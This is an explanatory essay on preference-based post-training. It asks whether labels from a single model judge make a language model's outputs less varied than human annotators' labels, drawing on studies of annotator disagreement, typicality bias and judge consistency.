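# Single model judges and disagreeing human annotators: does consistent grading make a language model's outputs less varied?

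## How comparisons between answers shape what a model writes

A language model writes text by repeatedly giving a probability to each possible next word and drawing one. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text, then adjust it to answer requests well. Much of this later work, called post-training, uses comparisons. Someone looks at two answers to the same request and says which is better, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the better one. Comparison became the standard form of feedback because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

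In the early years, paid people judged which of two answers was better. Today, another language model is often prompted to do this. People who see the same two answers often disagree, whereas a single model judge tends to return the same verdict each time. Whether this consistency makes the trained model's answers less varied than training on people's verdicts would have depends on how a verdict changes the model.

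### From two answers to a label

To make a preference pair, developers start with a prompt, the text of a request. They sample two answers to it, usually from the model they are about to tune, and a human annotator picks one. They store the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's reactions to chatbot answers. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and its answer was preferred. A fact can settle that comparison, but not one between the two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, from two different chatbots, that Lambert gives as an example. A preference between the poems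 would still be recorded in exactly the same form. "Chosen" only means better than the alternative shown, so both answers may be right or both wrong.

The record of a comparison usually leaves out how strongly the annotator preferred one answer. Annotators often mark a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and developers then reduce the mark to a choice of A or B before training. Meta made an exception for its Llama 2 model and included the strength of the preference in the training formula. Annotators may also see more than two answers at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early assistant model, with about 40 contractors who ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Each ranking breaks down into all the pairs it contains, so four answers yield 6 pairs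 and nine yield 36.

### What training does with the label

In the simplest use of the labels, developers discard the rejected answers and train the model to reproduce the chosen ones, just as they would train it on answers written by experts. In a common version of this, rejection sampling, the model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, a second model scores them, and developers fine-tune on the highest-scoring ones. They can select the best answer to each prompt, which keeps every prompt in the data, or the best answers overall, which can keep two answers to one prompt and none to another, as in Lambert's five-prompt example.

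The scorer in rejection sampling is a reward model. Developers make one by taking a language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. They fit it to the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and applies to paired comparisons of any kind:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( r(A) − r(B) )

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the difference z between two answers' scores into the probability that the first is chosen over the second. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. A vote of 60 to 40 corresponds to a lead of about 0.4. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, because the differences stay the same. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which for each pair means lowering −log sigmoid( r(chosen)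 − r(rejected) ). Liu and colleagues point out that this formula assumes all annotators share one underlying preference, so it can account for disagreement between two annotators only as chance.

Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to work. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers likelier, over tens of thousands of prompts. When the labels behind the reward model come from people, the whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Without a brake it runs into over-optimisation: past some point, higher scores go with worse answers, because training has found text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They maximise

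average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

in which

- x is a prompt, and y is an answer that the model in training writes to it;
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer;
- π is the model in training, taken as a set of probabilities over possible answers;
- π₀ is the starting model, which stays fixed;
- KL( π ‖ π₀ ), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and grows large when π puts weight on answers that π₀ would rarely write;
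- β is a positive number that sets the price of drift.

Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say it also keeps the answers diverse and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring one. How much the penalty protects the less popular side of a divided vote depends on β.

The model that does best under this objective has a simple form. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

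π₀(y) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

which is to say that it keeps the starting model's habits and tilts them towards higher scores, more steeply the smaller β is.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) builds on that result to do without the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the expression round so that it gives the score in terms of the two models. Apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt, r(x, y) equals β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ). Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the constant cancels, since only differences count. What remains is a quantity that developers can compute from the preference pairs and the two language models alone. With A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one, training lowers

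−log sigmoid( β · log[ π(A) / π₀(A) ] − β · log[ π(B) / π₀(B) ] )

Each update pushes the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and the push is strongest on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. But the expression depends only on the gap between A and B, and in practice the probabilities of both answers often fall, the rejected answer's further than the chosen one's.

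### When the judge is a model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, works the same way, except that a model provides the labels instead of people. In the statistical terms of Liu and colleagues, the model's probability of preferring A to B replaces the human probability.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, as the judge. Its prompt contained instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text to respond to, and the two candidate answers. They took the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as its next word, which gave a graded label such as 0.6 to 0.4. The 0.6 is one model's probability, not a count of votes. Because the order of the answers can affect the judge's preference, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used reinforcement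 learning as in RLHF. For the comparison with human feedback, they trained reward models on the same datasets with the original human labels. They also tried a version without a reward model, in which the judge rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during training and the rating served as the reward.

Much of the appeal of model labels is their price. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, while one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now use labels from models. In UltraFeedback, the first of these to become prominent, a model rated several answers to each prompt. The usual way to form a pair from such ratings is to match the top-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. For some recent datasets, including those for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers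 skipped the judging and took the chosen answers from a large model and the rejected answers from a small one. The leading companies still buy human labels too, but they do not disclose the proportion.

### Measuring output variety

Output variety is how much a model's answers differ in wording or meaning. Researchers measure it by giving a model the same prompt many times and comparing the answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

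To measure variety in wording, they counted the distinct sequences of one to five tokens (words or pieces of words) across the answers. A longer text contains more distinct sequences by chance alone, so they divided the count by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would produce in a text of the same length.

Comparing the meanings of answers requires another tool, the sentence embedding, which is a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average distance between the embeddings of each pair of answers is 0 when all the answers are identical and close to 1 when they have little in common.

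The Vendi Score uses the same embeddings to calculate an effective number of distinct answers. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. Two unrelated groups of eight identical answers score 2. If the split is fifteen to one, the score drops to about 1.3, because a rare alternative adds little. The average distance is based on the same embeddings, so agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

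Variety in wording and variety in meaning can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues compared the untuned version of Olmo 3 with a version its developers had tuned to reason step by step. The wording measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A claim that a model has become "less varied" therefore needs to specify the measure used.

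A model that makes fewer mistakes is less varied for that reason alone, so the same researchers measured the distance again among correct answers only. Less than a tenth of the decline in variety remained on HumanEval, a programming test, but 83% remained on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions about form.

### The argument

Lambert's book gives a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. The argument about variety starts from a doubt that all disagreement between annotators is noise. Some of it is noise in the strict sense, error or chance that would not recur if the same person labelled the pair again. Some of it may be taste, a stable difference between people in which of two acceptable answers they prefer.

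Imagine a hundred pairs of goldfish poems, each pair with one poem in rhyme and one in free verse, and a population in which 60% of people always favour rhyme and 40% always favour free verse. If each pair goes to one annotator at random, free verse will win about 40 times. A single judge that leans towards rhyme on every pair will never select it. Generalised, the argument runs as follows:

1. People's verdicts on the same preference pair differ, so that many pairs have a split vote, with a substantial share of annotators on each side.
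2. Part of that difference is taste, not error.
3. A single model judge varies less than a group of annotators. It tends to give the same verdict when it meets the same pair again (its repeatability), and it may strongly favour one answer on pairs that divide people (its decisiveness).
4. The answers that such a judge selects are therefore of fewer kinds than the answers that a group of annotators selects.
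5. Training passes this difference on to the model's outputs.

Therefore a model trained on one judge's labels has less output variety than the same model trained on people's labels.

To conclude that grading by a single model judge makes a model's outputs less varied, we would need to show that training on the judge's labels narrows them more than training on people's labels does, with the same starting model and the same pairs of answers. Evidence that preference training narrows a model's outputs would not be enough, because that might happen whoever supplies the labels.

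## Why human annotators disagree

In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social skills, three annotators each gave every sample one of four labels. All three chose the same label for only 39% of the samples, compared with the 6% expected from random guessing. Their disagreement on the other 61% would not have been visible if each sample had received only one label.

A label records a choice but not the reason for it, and two annotators can disagree for at least four reasons. One of them may have no settled view and might choose the other answer tomorrow. One may have misread an answer or clicked the wrong button. The request may be ambiguous, so that each annotator is judging the answers against a different question. Finally, they may consistently want different things from an answer, and only this last kind of disagreement is a difference in taste.

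### Telling taste from the other causes

Researchers can test whether an annotator has a settled view by showing the same person the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this in a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, with one answer in each pair written using the stored facts and the other without them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. These figures are rough because there were so few comparisons.

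Suppose that two annotators have identical preferences, and that each independently departs from them one time in five. Both follow their preferences on 64% of pairs and both depart from them on 4%, so they agree on 68% of pairs, as often as the participants agreed with their own earlier choices. Annotators can therefore disagree on about a third of pairs without differing in taste. The sign that their tastes differ is that they disagree with one another more often than with their own earlier labels.

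Some of this inconsistency arises because annotators have no settled preference, rather than because they are careless. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the PRISM data for cases in which one person had scored the identical answer more than once. One annotator gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers call this a non-attitude, meaning that the person has no preference to report but must still give a number. Another annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suspect that this was a constructed preference, formed on the spot from whatever came to mind. A neutral answer can seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. Among 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, they counted 25 non-attitudes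 and 14 constructed preferences. These shares are not rates for annotation in general, because the researchers chose the 44 for being inconsistent.

Slips are easier to catch, because an annotator who labels the same pair twice will rarely click the wrong button both times. Collecting labels from several people also helps. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) kept only items with at least four labels, because one dissenter among three may have misclicked. Random mistakes by two annotators on the same item might be 100 times less likely than a mistake by one, so a vote of two against two is unlikely to come from slips. It could easily come from four people with no settled view, who would split evenly three times in eight if each chose at random. Larger panels, such as the 25 annotators per item in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), measure the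 split more precisely but don't show what caused it.

Both checks can fail to detect an ambiguous request, because someone who reads a question one way today will probably read it the same way next week, and others may share that reading. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Instructions to annotators can be ambiguous in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and each may apply that meaning consistently. Researchers have to ask annotators for their reasons to discover this. If a clearer request then removes the disagreement, ambiguity was the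 cause, since differences in taste would remain.

Strict instructions can also make annotators' labels agree while their tastes still differ. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, classifying television programmes by violence, pursued agreement so intently that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll propose treating disagreement according to the task. When people count how often a name occurs in a document, disagreement means that someone has miscounted. When they judge whether a remark is sexist, they draw on their own experience and beliefs, and there is no single correct label. Preference pairs span this whole range, from a question about the South African president to a choice between two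 poems about a goldfish.

Disagreement also depends on the form of the question. Chua and colleagues showed each of 107 prompts to three Malaysian participants, who marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers. An annotator forced to choose between two such answers would still have to rank one below the other. This result shows how often annotators may have to choose between acceptable answers, but it doesn't show that their tastes differ. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same condition.

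Developers seldom collect the data these checks require. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), preference datasets do not reliably identify who gave each label, and they usually include no direct measure of the annotator's state at the time or of what the annotator had seen beforehand.

### What divided annotators in two large datasets

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained each annotator's labels for two datasets whose makers had previously released only combined labels. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots.

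For MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. They either called a tie or chose the better answer and marked it as slightly or significantly better. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the two answers in each of about 12,000 pairs separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The researchers then subtracted one score from the other to get a preference, counting a gap of 1 as slight and a gap of 2 or more as significant.

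A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed over which answer was better, unless every annotator had marked a tie or only a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. MultiPref has the higher rate under the broader definition but the lower rate under the narrower one, which suggests that the broader rates depend partly on how annotators had to express their verdicts. The narrower count is more useful for the argument about variety because it leaves out pairs on which one side had only a slight preference.

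The researchers measured overall agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily than small ones. Kappa is 0 when two annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, so annotators agreed more than chance would explain, but far from completely.

To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

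| Cause | What annotators differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing was better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to expect of the reader | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
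| Safety | Whether caution was in place | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing was better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake in an answer mattered, or whether there was one | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Annotators as a group are known to prefer long answers, but individuals often disagree about how long an answer should be. When a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Disagreements about length, format and complexity can be matters of taste, as can those about creative writing. Other disagreements arise because the task is underspecified, and a clearer request might resolve them. For example, when a user tells a chatbot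 to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one answer describes the server and the other imitates its command prompt.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that most disagreements come from individual predilections rather than annotators' errors. The "errors" in their list of causes are mistakes in the models' answers, such as invented facts, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. The list does not cover annotators who made a mistake or had no settled view, because nobody can see that by reading the answers. The researchers also did not classify pairs on which annotators agreed. Many of those pairs presumably differ in length and format too, so a visible difference between two answers may or may not explain why annotators disagreed. The three researchers themselves agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of just under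 0.6 for each dataset. Their work shows that plausible reasons for disagreement are easy to find, but they would have had to go back to the annotators to show that those reasons caused it.

### A recipe in nonsense verse

Zhang and colleagues attribute annotators' disagreement over one pair of responses in MultiPref to aesthetic taste. The prompt is a request for a refried-beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. One response opens with a "mumbling pot where the sizzle-hiss plays", while the other begins in a "kitchen-bramble" and soon includes the phrase "Twas' beans to be mashing".

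Carroll's poem begins with "'Twas". The second version echoes this in the beans that "'twas" time to mash, while the first uses invented noises such as sizzle-hiss. A reader who wants a close parody has a reason to choose the second, and someone who enjoys the sound of nonsense may prefer the first. There is no fact to check, and reading more carefully would not require either reader to change their mind.

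The same split could also have causes other than taste. An annotator who meant to cook the beans might choose whichever version was easier to follow, in which case the request was ambiguous between a recipe and a poem. Another might find the two equally silly and pick one at random. To show that taste was the cause, researchers would have to ask the same annotators to judge this pair again, along with other parodies. If those who chose the echo of Carroll did so again, and also preferred the closer imitation among the other parodies, their choices would reflect a lasting taste.

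### Whether differences between annotators last

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting differences of this kind, though not in preference pairs. In their main dataset, four annotators judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each decision in writing. The researchers turned every label and explanation into an embedding, then subtracted the part that reflected the two sentences. They trained a classifier to identify the annotator from what was left.

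On sentences not used in training, the classifier named the right annotator 57% of the time from a single annotation and 96% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person, compared with 25% for guessing. A second dataset, about how closely sentences paraphrase each other, showed the same pattern. We would expect this if annotators differ in taste, because averaging many annotations reduces chance variation and reveals tendencies too weak to see in a single judgement.

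The differences were also regular enough for a language model to learn. Chen and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train a separate version of a small model for each annotator. That annotator's response was the chosen one, and another annotator's response to the same item was the rejected one. These models imitated individual annotators better than models fine-tuned only on each annotator's responses.

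Some of what the classifier and the models detected was probably writing style. One annotator wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used the first person more. The annotators also differed in their labels, as one chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction". But habits in judging what a sentence implies are fairly different from preferences between two poems. The study makes it more plausible that preference labels reflect annotators' lasting tastes, but it doesn't measure how much they do.

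### The case that disagreement is mostly noise

Much of the case for noise relies on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), researchers randomly flipped a growing share of the labels in several datasets and trained reward models on the results. The reward models' confidence in the preferred answer fell towards 50% sooner for HH-RLHF and another dataset, LMSYS, than for the rest. The researchers suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier to begin with.

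That is a reasonable guess, but there are other possible explanations. HH-RLHF also contains many more pairs of similar answers, which almost anyone would find hard to choose between. And a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula would be just as uncertain if half the annotators firmly preferred one kind of answer and half the other, since it learns only how often each kind wins. Anthropic's instructions allowed for such a split. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that the company largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" meant.

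In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts who rated answers about mental health disagreed in ways that reflected their professional frameworks and norms. If most disagreement came from carelessness or ignorance, experts should mostly agree. The finding is therefore evidence against the view that disagreement is entirely noise, at least in fields where experts belong to different schools of thought.

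Inconsistent labels can lean in one direction rather than scatter evenly around a common view. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Labels that a developer dismisses as noise can therefore bias a model.

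Even if all disagreement between annotators were chance, their labels would still vary more than a single judge's, and the prediction that one judge narrows the data would still hold. But the variety in the human labels would not reflect anyone's preferences, and it would let in bad answers along with unusual ones. The premise that some disagreement is taste matters mainly because it gives people a reason to care about losing that variety.

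### Tastes that people share

Annotators who disagree about many things may still share some preferences. If nearly all of them prefer one kind of answer, their labels will make a model's outputs less varied too. This is the most serious problem with relying on human labels for variety. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people generally prefer familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before, and to judge a statement truer when it is easy to understand. The paper calls the resulting bias in preference labels typicality bias.

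They measured how typical a text is by the probability that a base model, meaning one not yet tuned, gives to it. They then split an answer's score into two parts:

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α · log π₀(y)

Here u(x, y) measures how well answer y does the task in prompt x, and π₀(y) is the base model's probability for that answer. α measures how strongly annotators favour typical text among answers that do the task equally well, and is zero if they have no such preference.

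To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They measured each answer's typicality as its average log-probability per token under a base model, then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to see how well the difference in typicality predicted which answer people had rated as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 (standard error about 0.07 for each). Being one standard deviation more typical than the other answer raised an answer's odds of winning by 42 to 47%. When the researchers used all 28,283 available pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

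Answers matched on correctness can still differ in other qualities. A base model may give a clear, well-organised answer a higher probability than a muddled one, and people may prefer it for its clarity. Some of α could then reflect good judgement rather than a preference for familiar text, but in both cases the labels favour text that the base model already tends to write.

With this two-part score, the model that does best under a drift penalty of strength β gives each answer a probability proportional to

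π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( u(x, y) / β )

The base model's probabilities now carry an exponent greater than 1, which makes likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer. Imagine three equally good jokes about coffee, to which the base model gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3, and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. No annotator needs to have thought the third joke any worse as a joke. (The measured values of α cannot go straight into this formula, because the researchers fitted them to averages per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.)

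Adding annotators does not remove a preference they all share. Suppose that half like puns and half dislike them, but all slightly prefer a familiar joke to a strange one. Pooling their labels cancels the disagreement over puns but leaves the preference for familiar jokes. Labels from another thousand such annotators would only make the estimate of that preference more precise. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, likewise list typicality bias among the causes of narrowing that persist as preference data grows. More data did help in their own experiments, where they trained models to reproduce people's answers to social surveys rather than to satisfy people's preferences. With enough examples, the variety of the models' answers came close to that of the respondents' answers.

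Typicality bias, a shared preference for familiar text, is a reason to choose human labels over a model judge's only if the judge's bias is stronger. *Verbalized Sampling* allows a rough comparison. The paper took 2,500 pairs from each of several datasets and measured how often five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability. The rate was 56% to 61% for HelpSteer2, which has human ratings, and 57% to 61% for UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. The paper did not match these pairs on correctness, and the two datasets contain different prompts and answers, so the similar rates could be a coincidence. If they are not, typicality bias narrows a model's outputs about as much with either kind of label, and any extra narrowing from a single judge must come from pairs on which people's tastes differ.

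## In what sense a model judge is uniform

A single model judge can narrow the data more than a group of people only on pairs that divide them, and only if its own verdicts there are more uniform than theirs. The usual claim is that model judges are "consistent", but the word covers at least four properties:

- repeatability: the judge gives the same verdict when it meets the same pair again;
- stability under a swap: the verdict stays the same when the two answers change places;
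- decisiveness: the judge strongly favours one answer on pairs over which people are divided;
- fixed taste: the judge favours the same kind of answer across many prompts.

Each of the hundred pairs of goldfish poems has one poem in rhyme and one in free verse. Suppose that the order within each pair is random and that neither form tends to be shorter. Five imaginary judges would label the pairs as follows.

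| The judge's rule | Repeatable | Stable under a swap | Decisive | Fixed taste | Wins for rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the rhyming poem | Yes | Yes | Yes | For rhyme | 100 |
| Call every pair a tie | Yes | Yes | No | None | 0, all ties |
| Choose the poem on the left | Yes | No | Yes | None | About 50 |
| Choose the shorter poem | Yes | Yes | Yes | For brevity | About 50 |
| Choose rhyme at random six times in ten | No | No | No | Slight, for rhyme | About 60 |

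The judge that calls every pair a tie is perfectly repeatable, but training on its labels favors neither rhyme nor free verse. The judge that picks the shorter poem keeps both forms in the data but removes the longer poem of every pair, so the poems vary less in length. Free verse disappears only under the judge that always picks the rhymed poem. Repeatability matters there because a less repeatable judge would sometimes pick free verse by chance.

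### Asking the same question again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. A judge could choose either answer or call a tie. The pairs came from ten kinds of task, including coding, ethics and roleplay. Both answers in a pair were good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately.

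At temperature 1, a common setting for how randomly a model picks its words, an average of 86% of a judge's verdicts on a pair matched its most common verdict for that pair. At temperature 0, where a model should always produce its most likely word, the average was 95%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to the way the provider's servers group requests and round numbers.

These averages cover pairs on which the judges' consistency varied widely. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 10. But each judge also had 8 pairs, mostly in coding, writing and reasoning, on which more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from its most common one. The order of the answers varied at random between trials, which may explain some of these changes.

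Yagubyan compares the 86% with agreement rates of 66% and 81% from two earlier studies of people. Those rates measure how often different people agree, so the closest equivalent is how often the two judges agree. The judges' most common verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 pairs (76%). By that measure, these two models from the same company disagree about as often as two people do.

Yagubyan's averages imply that two runs at temperature 1 agree on roughly 80% of pairs, which is lower than 86% because either run can depart from the most common verdict. In the study of stored facts described earlier, the ten people who rejudged chatbot answers after three days repeated 68% of their choices. The model judges' verdicts therefore look more repeatable than people's, but the two studies used different pairs and the human figure is rough.

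Developers can make a judge even more repeatable by using its probabilities for the two answers as the label, as Lee and colleagues did, instead of sampling a single verdict from them. This removes nearly all the variation between runs.

A judge's verdicts also depend on how its instructions are worded. When Yagubyan reworded them without changing their meaning, the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Developers normally keep the wording fixed during a training run, so one choice of wording can determine how contested pairs are labeled throughout a dataset, without making the labels in that run more varied.

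### Weighing the same qualities in the same way

In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied how consistently reviewers turn their opinions of a paper's qualities into an overall rating. They used about 27,800 reviews each from people, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all of papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2024. Every review scored a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating from 1 to 10.

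For each kind of reviewer, Kitch and Shah found the rule that best predicted the overall rating from the three scores, requiring only that a higher score never lower the prediction. The average squared error that remains is the irreducible error, which would be zero for a reviewer who always gave the same overall rating for the same three scores.

It was 0.321 for GPT-4o, 1.139 for Llama and 1.251 for people. The typical miss was about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale for GPT-4o and 1.1 for the other two. Many people wrote the human reviews, so we would expect them to weigh the three qualities differently. More surprisingly, one Llama model was almost as scattered as all of them together, so using a single model does not guarantee uniform judgement.

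The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about repeatability. First, a reviewer could score the same paper's soundness as 2 one day and 4 the next and still have no irreducible error, as long as the overall rating changed to match. Second, GPT-4o used a narrower range of scores than people did. If its overall ratings were also bunched together, its errors would be small for that reason alone.

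### Swapping the answers

In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini most often chose answer A on 21 of the 29 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17. Yagubyan treats this as a preference for whichever answer comes first. But GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A, and Yagubyan acknowledges that a preference for its own writing could explain part of GPT-4o-mini's result.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured the effect of order more directly. They used two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, to judge pairs of very short stories, testing the versions saved after each stage of training. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Post-training made these judges more sensitive to order when the question was which story was more creative. The judge's probabilities for the two orders differed by 0.15 on average in the untuned version of each family, compared with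 0.37 in the final version of OLMo-2 and 0.21 in the final version of Zephyr.

The effect of a judge's bias towards the first answer depends on how developers order the answers. If they show each pair once in a random order, the bias adds random noise to the labels, much as a careless annotator would. If they average the judge's results over both orders, the bias cancels out, and a pair on which the judge has no other preference comes out close to a tie. The bias favours one kind of answer only if that kind always comes first, for instance because the same model always supplies answer A.

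### Deciding what divides people

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the clearest example of a judge that decides cases on which people are split. The researchers made 60 pairs of short stories, each pair based on a single premise. One story came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, and the other from a model by the same company without that training. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and 20 compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

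Seven students of English and psychology read every pair of stories without knowing which model had written which, and had to choose one story from each pair. The judge was a fixed combination of Llama and Qwen models. It scored each story from 1 to 5 on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, and the story with the higher average won.

The judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, or 98.3%, while the readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. On the DeepSeek pairs, the readers gave R1 only 42.9% of their votes, but the judge chose it in 19 pairs out of 20.

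Counting only the winner of each pair exaggerates a small lead, so a share of pairs is not directly comparable to a share of votes. This explains little of the gap here. If each of the seven readers had independently favoured the reasoning model's story with a probability of 55.2%, a majority would have favoured it in about 61% of pairs.

Two readers chose the same story 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers nonetheless attribute much of the disagreement to readers' different priorities. Their main evidence is that each reader's overall choice tended to match that reader's own judgments of particular qualities, and that these qualities differed from reader to reader. However, readers judged the qualities at the same time as they made their overall choice, so a passing impression of one story could have influenced all their judgments of that pair.

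The totals for individual readers are better evidence of taste. One reader chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. Over 60 pairs, chance alone would seldom put a reader more than about 13 points from the average of 55.2%. At least some readers therefore had a lasting preference for one kind of story, and the judge's labels reflect only one side of that disagreement.

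The judge produced this result while favouring the winners only slightly. It scored the reasoning models' stories 0.41 points higher on average, and only 0.21 points higher on the DeepSeek pairs. If developers record only the winner, a small lead that nearly always goes to the same side has the same effect as a large one. The judge gave both stories the same authenticity score in 16 of the 60 pairs, but averaging the five scores left no ties.

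Yagubyan found a similar contrast between scores and verdicts. When the two judges scored each answer on its own, the answers in a pair differed by an average of 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet on about a third of the pairs, a judge asked to compare the answers gave the same verdict in all 50 trials. Asking for a comparison can produce a unanimous result even when the scores barely differ.

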